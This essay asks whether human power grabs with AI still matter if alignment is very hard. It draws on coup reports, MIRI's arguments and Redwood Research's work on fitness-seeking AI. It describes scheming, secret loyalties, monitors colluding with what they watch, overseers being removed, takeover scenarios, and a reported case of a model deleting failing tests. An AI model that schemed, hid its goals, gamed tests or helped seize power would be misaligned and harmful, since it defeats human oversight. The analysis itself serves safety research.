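# Does the risk of human power grabs matter if AI alignment is very hard?

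## The question, and the case in which AI does what it is told

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI distinguish two ways most people could lose all say in how they are governed. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power to pursue their own goals, against the will of the people who built or run them. In a human power grab, one person or a small group uses AI to gain power over a state or the world without legitimate authority. This would include a coup that used robots instead of soldiers, or an elected president gradually removing every limit on presidential power by using AI to do work that officials would have refused to do.

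AI takeover and human power grabs differ in whether the AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers or operators intend. (Some writers use "aligned" in a stronger sense, to mean that an AI has good values, and such an AI would presumably refuse to help with a coup at all.) An AI takeover would result from failed alignment, whereas a human power grab seems to require successful alignment, since the plotter needs AI that follows orders. Someone who expects alignment to fail might therefore stop worrying about who gives the orders, reasoning that nobody will be giving them for long. Should that person still care who controls AI?

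Many people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, lean towards not caring about human power grabs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the decisions that very fast AI progress would force on the world, describes their view as "all or nothing": either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses power, or it succeeds and people use aligned AI to solve their remaining problems. Human power grabs play no part in either outcome. The paper opposes this view, mainly by arguing that even if alignment succeeds, some challenges will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

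People who write about power grabs have given less attention to the case in which alignment fails, although doubts about alignment are common. The same paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which just over half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that an inability to control future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

### Three meanings of "alignment is very hard"

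The phrase covers at least three different forecasts, and they leave a would-be ruler in very different positions.

Alignment might fail at every level of capability, so that nobody can get even a modest system to reliably do what its operators want. Operators would then see failures early and often. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) judge in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people would be less likely to stage a coup with obviously misaligned AI. That seems right, though reckless or desperate people might still try.

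Alignment might instead hold up for a while and fail only for superhuman systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how this could happen. Developers have relied on human evaluators to spot bad behaviour, which they then penalise, and this stops working once systems misbehave in ways the evaluators cannot notice or understand. In that case, much depends on whether AI becomes strong enough to carry out a coup before it becomes too strong to align. If it does, there is a period in which a plotter can have an AI that is both obedient and strong enough, and an ordinary human power grab remains possible. If it does not, nobody can safely trust any AI capable of a coup to carry one out.

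Alignment might also fail without anyone noticing. A capable system with goals of its own has a reason to behave well in training and for some time afterwards, because developers deploy systems that behave well and correct or shut down those that don't. Hiding its goals in this way until it can safely pursue them is called scheming. By the time anyone discovers the scheming, the system may have copied itself many times and compromised the mechanisms for shutting it down. Until then, its operators have what might be called a controllable-looking AI, a misaligned system that follows instructions well enough for them to believe they control it. Someone plotting to seize power with such a system therefore sees no reason to hold back.

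A failure that begins only at superhuman level can also go unnoticed, so more than one of these forecasts may be true. But an argument that works for one may not work for another, so anyone who claims that power grabs don't matter because alignment is hard has to say which kind of difficulty they mean.

### Why coups have needed many people

Most writers on human power grabs set these difficulties aside and assume that advanced AI reliably does what its controller wants. This assumption is the natural place to start, because it lets us see what AI would add to a plotter's chances if alignment were solved. Davidson and colleagues set out the case at length in an April 2025 report published through the research organisation Forethought.

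The report concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. It also estimates how much of this labour one company could command. It divides the computing power that the largest AI company might have by 2030, about 10²³ operations per second, by that of a human brain, estimated at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI matches the brain's efficiency, the company could run between one million and ten billion human-equivalent copies. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with roughly 1,800 for an American worker, so together they could do the work of 5 million to 50 billion full-time workers.

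The equivalent of about 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide. A single company's AI workforce would be a quarter as large at the low end of the range and 2,500 times as large at the high end. Davidson and colleagues find the high end more plausible, partly because they expect AI to become more efficient than the brain. The estimate is an extrapolation that depends on a big assumption, but even its low end would put the labour of several million experts under one management.

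But labour alone has never been enough for a coup. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them can refuse. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, the two most senior officials of the US Justice Department left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Soldiers often decline to join coups, and whistleblowers make it harder for companies to hide unethical behaviour. Political scientists model coups as coordination games because each officer's choice depends on what he expects the other officers to do. A plotter must first win over many people, or convince them that the others already support him.

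AI that can do these people's jobs removes the need to persuade them. Before a coup, the plotter doesn't have to tell anyone who might give the plan away. During it, he may need only a fraction of the armed forces, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Afterwards, strikes and civil disobedience lose their force if machines can keep the economy and the ministries running, and the new ruler can discard even the allies who helped him. He might stay in power indefinitely by setting AI systems to preserve and pursue his aims far into the future. If his country also led the world in AI, he might extend his control well beyond its borders.

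Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, makes the point more generally in her notes *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, which develop an idea from the researcher Nora Ammann. Formal checks such as law and elections, the spread of money and military force across many hands, and the public's access to information all restrain the powerful today. Hadshar observes that losing one check makes the others easier to erode. For example, a leader can more easily ignore a court ruling when doing so no longer requires anyone's cooperation.

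### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three features of advanced AI that could remove the human check.

An AI has singular loyalty when it openly obeys one leader instead of the law or an institution. A head of state, a military commander or the chief executive of an AI company could bring this about without planning a coup at the time. Leaders like tools that obey them, and they can point to their real authority. In one of the report's scenarios, officials buy robots to replace soldiers while tension with a rival power is rising. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, and the robots carry out some illegal orders. In another scenario, a company trains the AIs that work as its engineers to follow any legal instruction, after managers argue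 that further ethical limits would hurt productivity. These AIs will therefore help with legal but unethical tasks, such as tampering with the loyalties of the next model.

It is hard to write rules that would prevent this. An AI system may have to act in a constitutional crisis in which the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal, and it may know less about the situation than a human officer would and be easier to fool. Davidson and colleagues think militaries are less likely to field AI trained to take part in coups than AI that had no training on the matter and might or might not obey orders to join one. So even in a scenario that more or less assumes alignment, a plotter would not know how the system would behave during a coup.

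An AI is secretly loyal if it covertly serves one person or group while appearing to serve its stated purpose. The report compares such an AI to a human spy. It would be more flexible than a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave on a few rare inputs, because it would work for its hidden principal in whatever situations came up. Executives at a leading AI company are the most likely people to install a secret loyalty, because they control the development process, but a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also manage it.

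When the report appeared, the deceptions researchers could train into models were basic and easy to discover. Inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent system would have taken a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably have noticed. The report predicts that automation will change this. An executive whose AI systems do the research can also have them insert the loyalty. One compromised generation of systems can then build the same loyalty into its successors, until some are used in the government and the army. Outside auditors with weaker AI may not be able to detect the loyalty.

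Secret loyalty and scheming would look much alike from the outside, because in both an AI system conceals what it is working towards and waits. The report itself makes this comparison and distinguishes the two by the origin of the deception, which emerges unintended from training in scheming but is someone's deliberate work in secret loyalty.

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. Unlike the two kinds of loyalty, it matters even if no army or ministry has adopted AI. Access could narrow between companies, as rising costs drive competitors out or a government merges them into one project. It could also narrow within a company. Executives might demand unrestricted and unmonitored use of systems that they withhold from their staff, and once AI does the research, human researchers no longer need access. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software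 improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at the recent rate, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. A competitor four months behind would then be roughly as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT. This estimate is his own judgement and is contested, but it explains why he takes a lead of a few months so seriously.

A small group with such a lead could design weapons without employing anyone who might reveal the plan, or hack the state's existing autonomous weapons. It could also use the AI for conventional politics, to produce propaganda, build alliances and exploit gaps in the constitution.

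A short story in the report illustrates how these factors reinforce each other. In 2030 the US government places all frontier AI development under Dr Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He alone can consult the project's AI adviser. At its suggestion, he orders the AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system, including those used in the military's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

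Every step of that plot depends on AI that pursues Reeves's goals. An AI adviser proposed the hidden loyalty, AI systems working as engineers installed it, and no human could check their work. Reeves's only evidence that the loyalty is to him is what the systems tell him.

The case is an argument from the history of coups, projections of computing power and invented scenarios, not from measurement. The authors make no claim about how many people would try to seize power if they could. They point out that people who try need not start out with that aim. Someone may want moderate power at first, or come to believe that a catastrophe will follow if he does not act. The authors also propose many protections, from audits for hidden loyalties to wider sharing of AI capabilities.

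### The same story with a different beneficiary

Davidson also breaks the threats of AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup into three steps each, which makes their resemblance easy to see.

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

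Both columns begin at the same starting point and end with AI systems seizing power. The last row differs only in who benefits, which depends on the middle row. The hacking, the weapons and the outmanoeuvring of opponents could be identical. A person who finds AI takeover credible has therefore already accepted most of the case for the coup scenario, namely that AI could overpower a state. They may still deny that a small group could control such AI.

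Using the word "control" assumes that the AI is aligned. Some people who outline the problem of extreme power concentration state this assumption openly. They ask the reader to suppose that AI reliably does what its operators want, concede that this is a lot to suppose, and describe what could go wrong even then. Elsewhere the assumption is implicit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, defines the risk of human takeover as takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence".

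Davidson and colleagues hold that there is a risk of AI-enabled coups whether or not people can align AI. If developers fail to align it and don't realise, somebody may attempt a coup with deceptively misaligned systems, and the coup might well succeed until the systems take power for themselves. This directly answers someone who expects alignment to fail, but only briefly. The three factors they go on to analyse describe AI that carries out a person's wishes, and they don't say how long a coup using misaligned AI might last or whether a plotter would foresee the danger.

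The table's two columns also make the two threats look more separate than they may turn out to be. In her notes, Hadshar places the ways power could become concentrated on a two-by-two grid. One axis runs from AI to humans, according to who ends up with the power. The other runs from power-seeking to emergent, according to whether anyone set out to concentrate power. A cabal of politicians with a ten-year plan to dismantle a democracy belongs near the power-seeking end, even though the plan is slow. If companies under competitive pressure release overwhelmingly persuasive AI before anyone has defences against it, the result belongs near the emergent end, even if it all happens within months. Human power grabs and AI takeovers are both power-seeking, but they sit at opposite ends of the first axis. Hadshar advises against insisting on a sharp line between them, because she expects cases to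 blend into one another.

She adds that a misaligned AI takeover could end in either of two ways, which the grid does not capture. One is power concentration, in which a small number of actors hold most of the power. The other is what she calls a power shift, in which power remains spread over a great many actors but none of them is human. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence piecemeal without anyone seizing it, could also end in a power shift. Hadshar does not say which result is more likely. The distinction matters when comparing the two threats, because a successful human power grab always leaves power with a few actors, whereas an AI takeover might leave it with a single ruler or millions of competing agents.

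### How an attempt could end

If alignment is solved, someone who tries to seize power with AI either ends up ruling or is stopped by other people with their own AI systems and armed forces.

If alignment is very hard, two more endings become possible. One is that the AI ends up ruling. It may turn on the plotter during the attempt, or help him win and remove him later, as Davidson and colleagues envisage. They also mention, without claiming it is plausible, a plan in which somebody deliberately releases a power-seeking AI and expects it to hand over the power it gains. Whether he would get anything depends entirely on how well the AI is aligned with him. The other ending is that the attempt fails, which becomes more likely in some ways because a misaligned system might make mistakes or reveal the plot.

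In the remaining case, the AI rules behind a human figurehead. The leader signs the decrees and believes he is in charge, while the AI systems around him decide what he hears and whether and how his orders are carried out. They might keep him on because other governments would rather deal with a person. It is unclear whether to count this as a human power grab or an AI takeover, and the answer may change over time without any visible sign. Just after the coup, no one, including the leader, may be able to tell whether he is a figurehead or a real dictator.

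## The argument that hard alignment makes human power grabs a lesser worry

Some people who expect alignment to fail think that a would-be dictator will almost never get as far as ruling the world. They accept that someone may try to do it with AI, but they doubt that anyone can succeed, and their reason has nothing to do with soldiers or courts. Their argument goes like this:

1. To rule the world indefinitely, a person would need superintelligent AI that serves him.
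2. When somebody first builds superintelligent AI, nobody will know how to make it serve anyone.
3. Superintelligent AI that does not serve its builder will take power from him, and will probably kill him along with everyone else.
4. So a person who builds superintelligence in order to rule will almost certainly lose his power or his life, and a lasting human dictatorship is much less likely than an AI takeover.

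The first premise is plausible because any ruler who wants to stay in power forever must eventually deal with superintelligence. If he leaves it to his rivals, they can overpower him, and if he builds it himself, he needs it to be aligned with him. The conclusion is about who ends up ruling, so it allows that people might start a coup with AI that only looks controllable. It is also a claim about likelihood, so the premises only have to be probable.

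### Why the builder would not be in control

Much of the support for this argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades and now wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Its essay *The Problem* (2025), written mostly by Rob Bensinger, sets out why MIRI's researchers expect alignment to fail. Developers train a modern AI system until it behaves as they want, rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. The essay compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors only for passing on their genes but left people craving sweet and fatty food. Those cravings were a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

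Testing would not solve this, because an AI that has no chance of taking over is in a different situation from one that could. MIRI compares such tests to trying to find out whether someone would abuse real power by giving him power in a board game while he knows you are watching.

An AI that can carry out long and difficult projects must keep working towards its goal despite obstacles, including people who try to switch it off or give it a new goal. This is a particular problem for a dictator, who will want to change his orders from time to time. If the AI has settled on some other goal, his authority to give new orders is an obstacle to that goal.

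MIRI therefore thinks it makes no difference whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship builds artificial superintelligence (ASI) first. It expects the ASI to control whoever builds it or, in the essay's words, "the ASI has you". MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. That figure is their judgement, and no existing measurement could confirm it.

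Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, made a similar point to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025. He imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, so that about ten minds would decide almost everything. Right now, he said, nobody would choose those minds' values, because alignment is unsolved. But he hopes for a better future with democratic processes for deciding what the values should be, and he does not conclude that the choice can wait.

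### What it would take to serve one person

In *A conversation on concentration of power* (April 2026), Joe Rogero, who works on MIRI's communications team, considers what serving a dictator would involve. The piece is an imagined dialogue based on at least two real conversations. In it, Norm fears that a few technocrats will build superintelligence and rule the world forever, and Joe thinks this is possible but not at all likely.

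Joe agrees with Norm about the present and disputes only the permanent dictatorship. AI can already help those who control it to watch and censor whole populations, manipulate policymakers and gather wealth through automation. Joe sees early signs of this and says that people will have to deal with it however AI develops.

In the dialogue, Norm gives the example of Elon Musk telling a superintelligent AI he owns to terraform Mars. Suppose the AI does exactly what he says. Making a planet habitable takes a vast amount of material, which the AI could take from Earth. Musk could add that the AI must leave people enough to live on comfortably, but then it would have to decide how much is enough. However long his instructions become, they will leave some decisions like this to the AI.

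Norm then suggests an AI that follows Musk's intent. Such an AI has to work out what Musk would want in cases he never mentioned. For example, it has to decide whether it may cut down half of California's redwoods to make room for solar panels if that gets him to Mars a few months sooner. If people object, it has to decide whether to go through years of permits or fight the American military. It could ask him every time, but so many questions would slow the project enormously. Otherwise it has to predict his answers, including which results would horrify him even though he would never have thought to forbid them.

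Even very good predictions wouldn't fully settle what Musk wants, because his wants, like everyone's, conflict. He might give opposite answers depending on how the AI phrased the question, and he might now disagree with what he used to think. A superintelligence could also change his mind about a great deal just by talking to him, so it would have partly shaped the wishes it then carried out.

Suppose the AI's owner gets drunk and orders it to get to Mars as fast as possible, whatever happens to the redwoods. If it obeys, he will regret the order once he is sober. An AI that obeys him in any state of mind also has a reason to steer him towards demands that are easy to meet. Rogero expects the owner of such an AI to end up as its puppet. Unlike the figurehead of a scheming AI, this owner would have his orders carried out, but the AI would have turned him into someone who gives orders that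 are easy to carry out.

To avoid this, the AI would have to care about what Musk would endorse on reflection, including what kind of person he would want to become. Norm recognises this as coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, an idea from MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI guided by CEV would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would "extrapolate" these improved wishes from people's actual ones, and the result is "coherent" because the AI acts where the improved wishes agree. Yudkowsky proposed CEV for humanity as a whole, while Norm and Joe's version covers only Musk.

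Rogero thinks that aligning a superintelligence to one man would be nearly as hard as aligning it to everyone. Developers would still have to give it a deep and lasting concern for somebody's considered wishes, which is most of the problem. Narrowing that concern to one person might add to the work, because the AI would have to pick him out precisely, protect his interests when he was asleep or drunk, and defer to nobody else unless he would want it to. Rogero grants that developers who had achieved CEV for everyone could probably aim it at one person without much trouble.

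Rogero does not rule out an AI that serves its owner less perfectly than this and still leaves the owner in charge. He thinks that among all possible minds there is probably one that would reshape the world to suit its owner's whims without reshaping the owner. But he thinks it would be very hard to build on purpose, because a superintelligence would pursue its goal so forcefully that a small error in the goal could ruin the result.

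If he is right, there is hardly any stage when developers can make a superintelligence serve a tyrant but cannot yet make it serve humanity, so permanent tyranny becomes a serious danger only once alignment is more or less solved. Rogero would worry about it then, and thinks the result could be horrible, if perhaps not as bad as extinction. But he expects the problem to be solvable through governance, transparency and what researchers would have learned about minds by solving alignment. Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, is less hopeful. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he suspects that the nature of advanced AI, or of the economy it creates, may favour concentrated power so strongly as to "defy any good solutions". If so, and the problem is left until after alignment, it may be too late to solve.

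### Uniting against a common threat

Some people also think that asking who should control AI does harm. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes their frustration in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024). They have just explained that everyone is about to die, and someone asks whose values the AI should have, which to them is like fighting over a poisoned banana.

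Carlsmith illustrates their view with *Game of Thrones*, in which an army of the dead invades a realm whose noble houses are fighting over the throne. The houses ought to stop fighting each other and march north together. Queen Cersei stays behind to secure the throne for her own family in case the dead are beaten, which weakens the defence that everyone, including her, depends on.

With AI, the harm would come through racing. A government that fears living under a rival's superintelligence will hurry to build its own, which leaves less time for alignment. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that people at AI companies already talk about building superintelligence before China does and then beating China. If nobody can control superintelligence, it will kill the winner of this race too.

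Carlsmith accepts that there are times to unite in this way, but he still asks about human rulers. One reason is that comparing AIs to an army of the dead assumes they are enemies, and the economist Robin Hanson, whose criticisms he is discussing, disputes this. He also points out that we have a great deal of history about people whose values conflict and almost none about AIs.

Carlsmith's main concern is that a common argument for fearing misaligned AI seems to apply to people as well. Yudkowsky argues that if an overwhelmingly powerful AI had values even slightly different from ours, the future it created might contain almost nothing we care about. But people's values also differ, so by the same reasoning most of us should be terrified of one another as dictators. Carlsmith suspects that value is less fragile than this, and thinks a great many people would do far better than a misaligned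 AI. He takes the comparison to show that the problem is as much about the balance of power as about values. People with different values live together now partly because none of them can impose their own on everyone else.

The *Game of Thrones* story also supports the argument less than it first seems to. Cersei is the one grabbing power, and the other houses would have done well to guard against her. The common threat is a good reason not to race for control of superintelligence, but people trying to stop someone else from winning that race are not behaving like Cersei.

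### Would simple obedience be enough?

Rogero counts an AI as serving its owner only if the owner is still glad of the results after careful reflection, which is a high standard. But an owner who regrets what happened to the redwoods can still be a tyrant. If the AI arrests whomever he tells it to, the people he rules will not much care whether it understands his deeper values. Many orders in a coup would also be narrow, such as guarding a building or breaking into a computer network. These tasks have a clear end, and a person can check whether the AI has done them.

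MIRI would reply that the tyrant fails at an earlier step. Its researchers separate outer alignment, the problem of choosing a goal that would turn out well if an AI pursued it, from inner alignment, the problem of getting an AI to adopt a chosen goal. The loss of the redwoods is a failure of outer alignment, like a badly worded wish in a fairy tale. MIRI thinks developers are a long way from being able to "make wishes" with a superintelligence, even bad ones. An AI may follow simple orders for years only because it is convenient. Similarly, a tiger that has learned from the whip not to eat its trainer does not want him to live, and if it were a little cleverer, it would realise that killing him would end the whipping.

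Rogero takes the same view of obedience in an October 2025 post titled *We won't get docile, brilliant AIs before we solve alignment*.

The comment thread under *The Problem* has a longer argument about whether obedience lasts. One defender of the essay imagined a city that raises a dragon. The keepers can learn a lot while the dragon is small, but once it is strong enough to burn the city, they have to hope that those lessons still hold, and they get only one try. It doesn't help if the dragon takes ten years to grow instead of a day, or if there are a hundred dragons, each with an owner who believes that his own will serve him.

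The defenders also illustrated the problem with made-up numbers. Suppose 24 things change between the stage when people can survive an AI's failures and the stage when they can't. If twelve of the changes show up early and clever people foresee another six, the other six still come as a surprise.

A critic in the thread replied that new conditions do not always break things. A machine that works in America usually works in Australia, so anyone who predicts failure has to say which differences matter and why. But the critic also thought it would be foolish to assume that AIs will keep behaving well once they can seize power just because they behaved well when they couldn't. A would-be dictator who plans to put AI in charge of his army has to make that assumption.

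The thread also contains a little evidence from real systems. One participant complained that Anthropic's AI model Sonnet was deleting software tests that its code had failed instead of fixing the code. So even a model far short of superintelligence did not reliably do a simple job the way its users intended. But programmers kept using such models despite their faults, and someone plotting a power grab might too.

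### A dictator may not need superintelligence

Edson Reistad, who commented on Rogero's dialogue, rejects the premise that a lasting dictatorship requires superintelligence. He argued in an earlier post, *The Front-Running Catastrophe*, that a stable totalitarian state could rely on mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI that helps with internal security. He thinks all of these require strictly weaker AI than a misaligned system capable of wiping out humanity.

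This argument compares what each takeover would require, and it seems plausible for someone who already holds office. A misaligned AI would have to defeat every government on Earth, starting without an army of its own. A president who wants to rule for life starts with an army, a police force and many officials who are used to obeying him, and he has only one country to subdue.

Weaker AI is probably also easier to direct, and MIRI's essay gives reasons to think so. Many goals are dangerous only when a very capable system pursues them. Many alignment problems do not appear in weak systems, and developers can fix the ones that do by trial and error, because mistakes with weak systems are survivable. This makes a period of strong but still obedient AI more likely.

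How much this helps a plotter depends on how capable an AI his plan needs. Watching a population takes far less capable AI than the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe. The closer his plan comes to needing superhuman AI, the less he can count on directing it easily.

People who think power grabs are the lesser worry can answer that a regime built on weaker AI would not last, because stronger AI would soon replace it. MIRI expects AI to spend little time near the human level, since computers are much faster than brains, developers can add hardware, and AI can help improve AI. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the best. If AI in general advances like this, a dictator's obedient systems will soon be out of date. He could replace them with a superintelligence, but he would be unable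 to control it. If he refused, somebody abroad might build one, which would leave him no safer.

Several people who commented on *The Problem* thought that MIRI had exaggerated how quickly machines go from competing with people to far surpassing them. One of the essay's defenders conceded the point. Chess programs could compete with people in the mid-1960s but took about forty years to become far better than any of them. In Go, the same progress took about eight years from 2009. The defender suggested saying instead that people usually cannot keep up for more than a handful of years once machines can compete with professionals.

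The critics cared about those years because researchers could spend them studying AI of roughly human ability and using it for alignment work. One critic thought that three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. But three years would also be plenty of time for a coup. So even if stronger AI arrives soon enough to end the dictator's rule, he might be in power when someone has to decide whether to build it.

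A ruler who seized power in a coup might well decide against continuing AI development if he understood the danger. In an online discussion of the report by Davidson and colleagues, one participant noted that a coup would end the AI race within the country where it happened, though not necessarily the race between countries. A ruler with no rivals at home could stop his own developers, but he would still have to worry about foreign ones.

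The claim that his regime would be short-lived therefore assumes that someone keeps building stronger AI. MIRI wants governments to prevent that through a worldwide ban on superintelligence and tight control over what developers need to build it. If the ban worked, no stronger systems would follow the dictator's, and he could stay in power without ever having to control a superintelligence. Rogero says that if people stall the race long enough to align AI, they will have to decide whom it is aligned to. A dictator who relied on weaker AI could take power much earlier, while the ban was in force and researchers were still working on alignment.

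## How an AI that only looks controllable could carry people to power

A would-be ruler doesn't need an aligned AI in order to try. A controllable-looking one is enough. This is the core of the opposing argument, which holds that human power grabs still matter when alignment is very hard. It has four steps:

1. Someone believes that he controls a very capable AI, and he acts on that belief.
2. The AI helps him. Its developers may have trained it to complete whatever tasks people give it, or he may offer access, resources and legal cover that it would struggle to get alone.
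3. To carry out the plan, he gets rid of the people who could have kept the AI in check, since most of them would oppose him.
4. Power ends up with him, with the AI, or with an AI that rules behind him while he serves as a figurehead.

None of these steps requires successful alignment. They are also compatible with MIRI's view that a superintelligence would escape its owner's control, because the first three can happen before it escapes.

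### Belief is enough to start a coup

Ordinary coups already depend on what officers expect one another to do. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to describe how plotters exploit this. A plotter might capture the radio station and announce that the senior generals support him. Or he might call the top officers together and tell them that they have all agreed to the coup, and each officer, hearing no objection, concludes that the others really have. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army could be enough for a coup even if the rest preferred the old government, because the rest could not safely find out what their colleagues thought.

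AI systems could fill the same role. Davidson told Filan that a plotter could succeed if 10% of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to him and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Even the 10% might not have to be truly loyal, because he might never have to give the orders that would reveal their real goals. If robots surround the parliament when he tells them to, and everyone assumes that they would also fire on his order, people may submit to him whether or not they are right.

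The plotter also has to be willing to rely on the AI. He may have seen no sign of misalignment, but he might go ahead even if he had. *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes the choice facing developers who keep finding misalignment in the middle of a race. They can deploy the AI with its faults, train harder against the warning signs, or lose. Training against the signs may remove them and leave the misalignment in place. Someone who has to seize power before an election or before a rival catches up is under similar pressure. Fear that the AI will betray him might still hold him back, but only if he sees the danger.

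### Why a misaligned AI would help

The simplest reason is that developers train AI to help. A misaligned AI that has learned to complete tasks may also complete them for someone plotting a coup, unless something in its training makes it refuse. It may treat the coup as a series of assignments, whether or not it wants the plotter to rule.

An AI with larger goals of its own has to decide whether helping is worthwhile. Carlsmith's 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power against people's wishes offers a way to analyse such decisions. Whether an AI goes rogue depends on how much it values the power it might gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how likely it is to fail, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be if it simply behaved. He gives the example of an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She could get $10 million,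 but she has only an even chance of getting away with it, and she would have to lie, steal and then live abroad under another name. The happier she is with her job, the less attractive the hack looks.

Now suppose the company's finance director tells her to make the transfer. She no longer has to hack anything, the payment has an authorised signature, and anyone who investigates will question him first. A human ally can change an AI's choice in a similar way. A president can give the AI access to military networks it would otherwise have to hack, and his orders make its conduct look lawful. Davidson told Filan that under current law it might be completely legal to program military robots to follow the head of state's instructions. So an AI that would find it too risky to take over on its own might still gain by helping a person take over first.

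One participant in an online discussion of the coups report called this "divide and rule". A misaligned AI offers greedy people opportunities to gain power, and its own influence grows along with theirs. The participant thought the conquistadors had done something similar, and that the strategy is harder where institutions stop people from gaining power illegitimately. On this view, a misaligned AI could exploit any official who would accept such an offer.

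### How the attempt removes the AI's overseers

When a government or company runs a powerful AI responsibly, many people oversee it. Engineers read records of what it has done, testers try to catch it misbehaving, officials can reject its recommendations, and somebody can switch it off. Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of the coups report who also works at Redwood Research, argued in the same discussion that an attempted coup would remove much of this protection. The plotter has to trust the AI to seize power for him, and he can't easily use people to control it because most people oppose what he is doing. The attempt would therefore make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves.

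This happens because the same people guard against both human power grabs and misaligned AI. An engineer who reads everything the AI does to check for misalignment will also discover that it is helping someone plan a coup. To keep the plan secret, the plotter has to stop her reading or replace her with someone he trusts, who may be much worse at catching a deceptive AI. Soldiers might refuse to join a coup, and if he replaces them with machines, he removes an obstacle both to himself and to any AI that comes to direct the machines.

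The protection would still be missing after the coup. Davidson mentioned that a military government in Ghana eventually handed power back to a more democratic one because so much of society was dissatisfied. A ruler who had replaced the dissatisfied people with AI could ignore them, and so could the AI if it later removed him.

One possible answer to Finnveden is that the plotter could use AI to watch the AI, since a monitoring system won't warn the newspapers as a human inspector might. Redwood Research thinks this could work fairly well with an AI that cares only about its own reward, because such a monitor gains nothing by covering for another copy of itself and may earn a reward for reporting it. But the monitor has no such reason to report misbehaviour too subtle for careful human inspectors to confirm, and a plotter who has dismissed most of his inspectors can confirm less. And if the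 monitor is scheming, it may share a long-term goal with the system it is watching and keep quiet.

He could also keep a small group of loyal experts. That would weaken Finnveden's argument, which is about what is likely and does not claim that every plotter must give up all human oversight. But those few people would be overseeing an AI workforce large enough to take over a country.

### One coup with three kinds of misaligned AI

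Once the people who oversee an AI are gone, the AI's goals determine who benefits. Imagine that President Marlow's final term is about to end. For three years an AI system named Steward has run much of the government's administration, and it now directs many of the army's machines. It has always done what Marlow asked, so he believes he controls it, and he asks it to help him stay in office. Steward agrees. Marlow knows most of his senior staff would object, so he dismisses the auditors who examine Steward, the engineers who can retrain it and the officers who can overrule it. On the day his term should end, the machines are guarding the capital and he is still president.

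Everything described so far could happen whatever is wrong with Steward. Suppose Steward only wants to score well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) uses the term "fitness-seeking" for a family of motivations centred on performing well in training and evaluation. Current systems already show signs of it. They sometimes write code that passes a particular test without solving the problem, or play down faults in their work to get a better score.

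Redwood Research thinks that many fitness-seekers would have little ambition, because people can very easily give them what they want. Different copies may also want different things, since each cares about its own reward. Time is another limit, because a system that seeks reward cares about the current "episode", meaning the set of actions that share a reward. If the episode ends when the system hands in a report, it is unlikely to have time to conquer a country. An AI that treated its whole deployment as one long episode would be more dangerous.

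This Steward helps Marlow because his office rates its work, so he doesn't have to win its loyalty. As long as he keeps the good ratings coming, Steward has no reason to remove him. If the coup succeeds, Marlow will be in power, even though alignment has failed and Steward has only ever pursued his aims to score well. Redwood Research warns that people trying to take power could sway fitness-seekers for this reason. It also speculates that some of these systems might side with whoever they expected to win, even without an offer, because the winner could so easily reward them afterwards.

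Marlow's position is still precarious. An AI that wants high ratings tries to do well only where someone might check, and Redwood Research compares the work it produces to a Potemkin village, which looks impressive but has little behind it. Because Marlow gives good news the best ratings, Steward might tell him that the ministries support him when they don't, and the coup might then collapse. A rival who took over the rating system could get Steward to work for them instead.

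Steward's motives might also change. Redwood Research worries that a fitness-seeker could pick up larger goals while working, particularly if someone gives it a very ambitious task, and that a single copy with such a goal could spread it to others through shared memory or messages. Taking over a country is a very ambitious task. Even if Steward still wanted only high marks, it might eventually decide that force was the most reliable way to get them. Redwood Research thinks that a fitness-seeker that could easily take over would be at high risk of doing so. Marlow therefore needs a Steward that is strong enough to seize the country for him but too weak to take it from him easily, and the range of capabilities that meets both conditions may be narrow.

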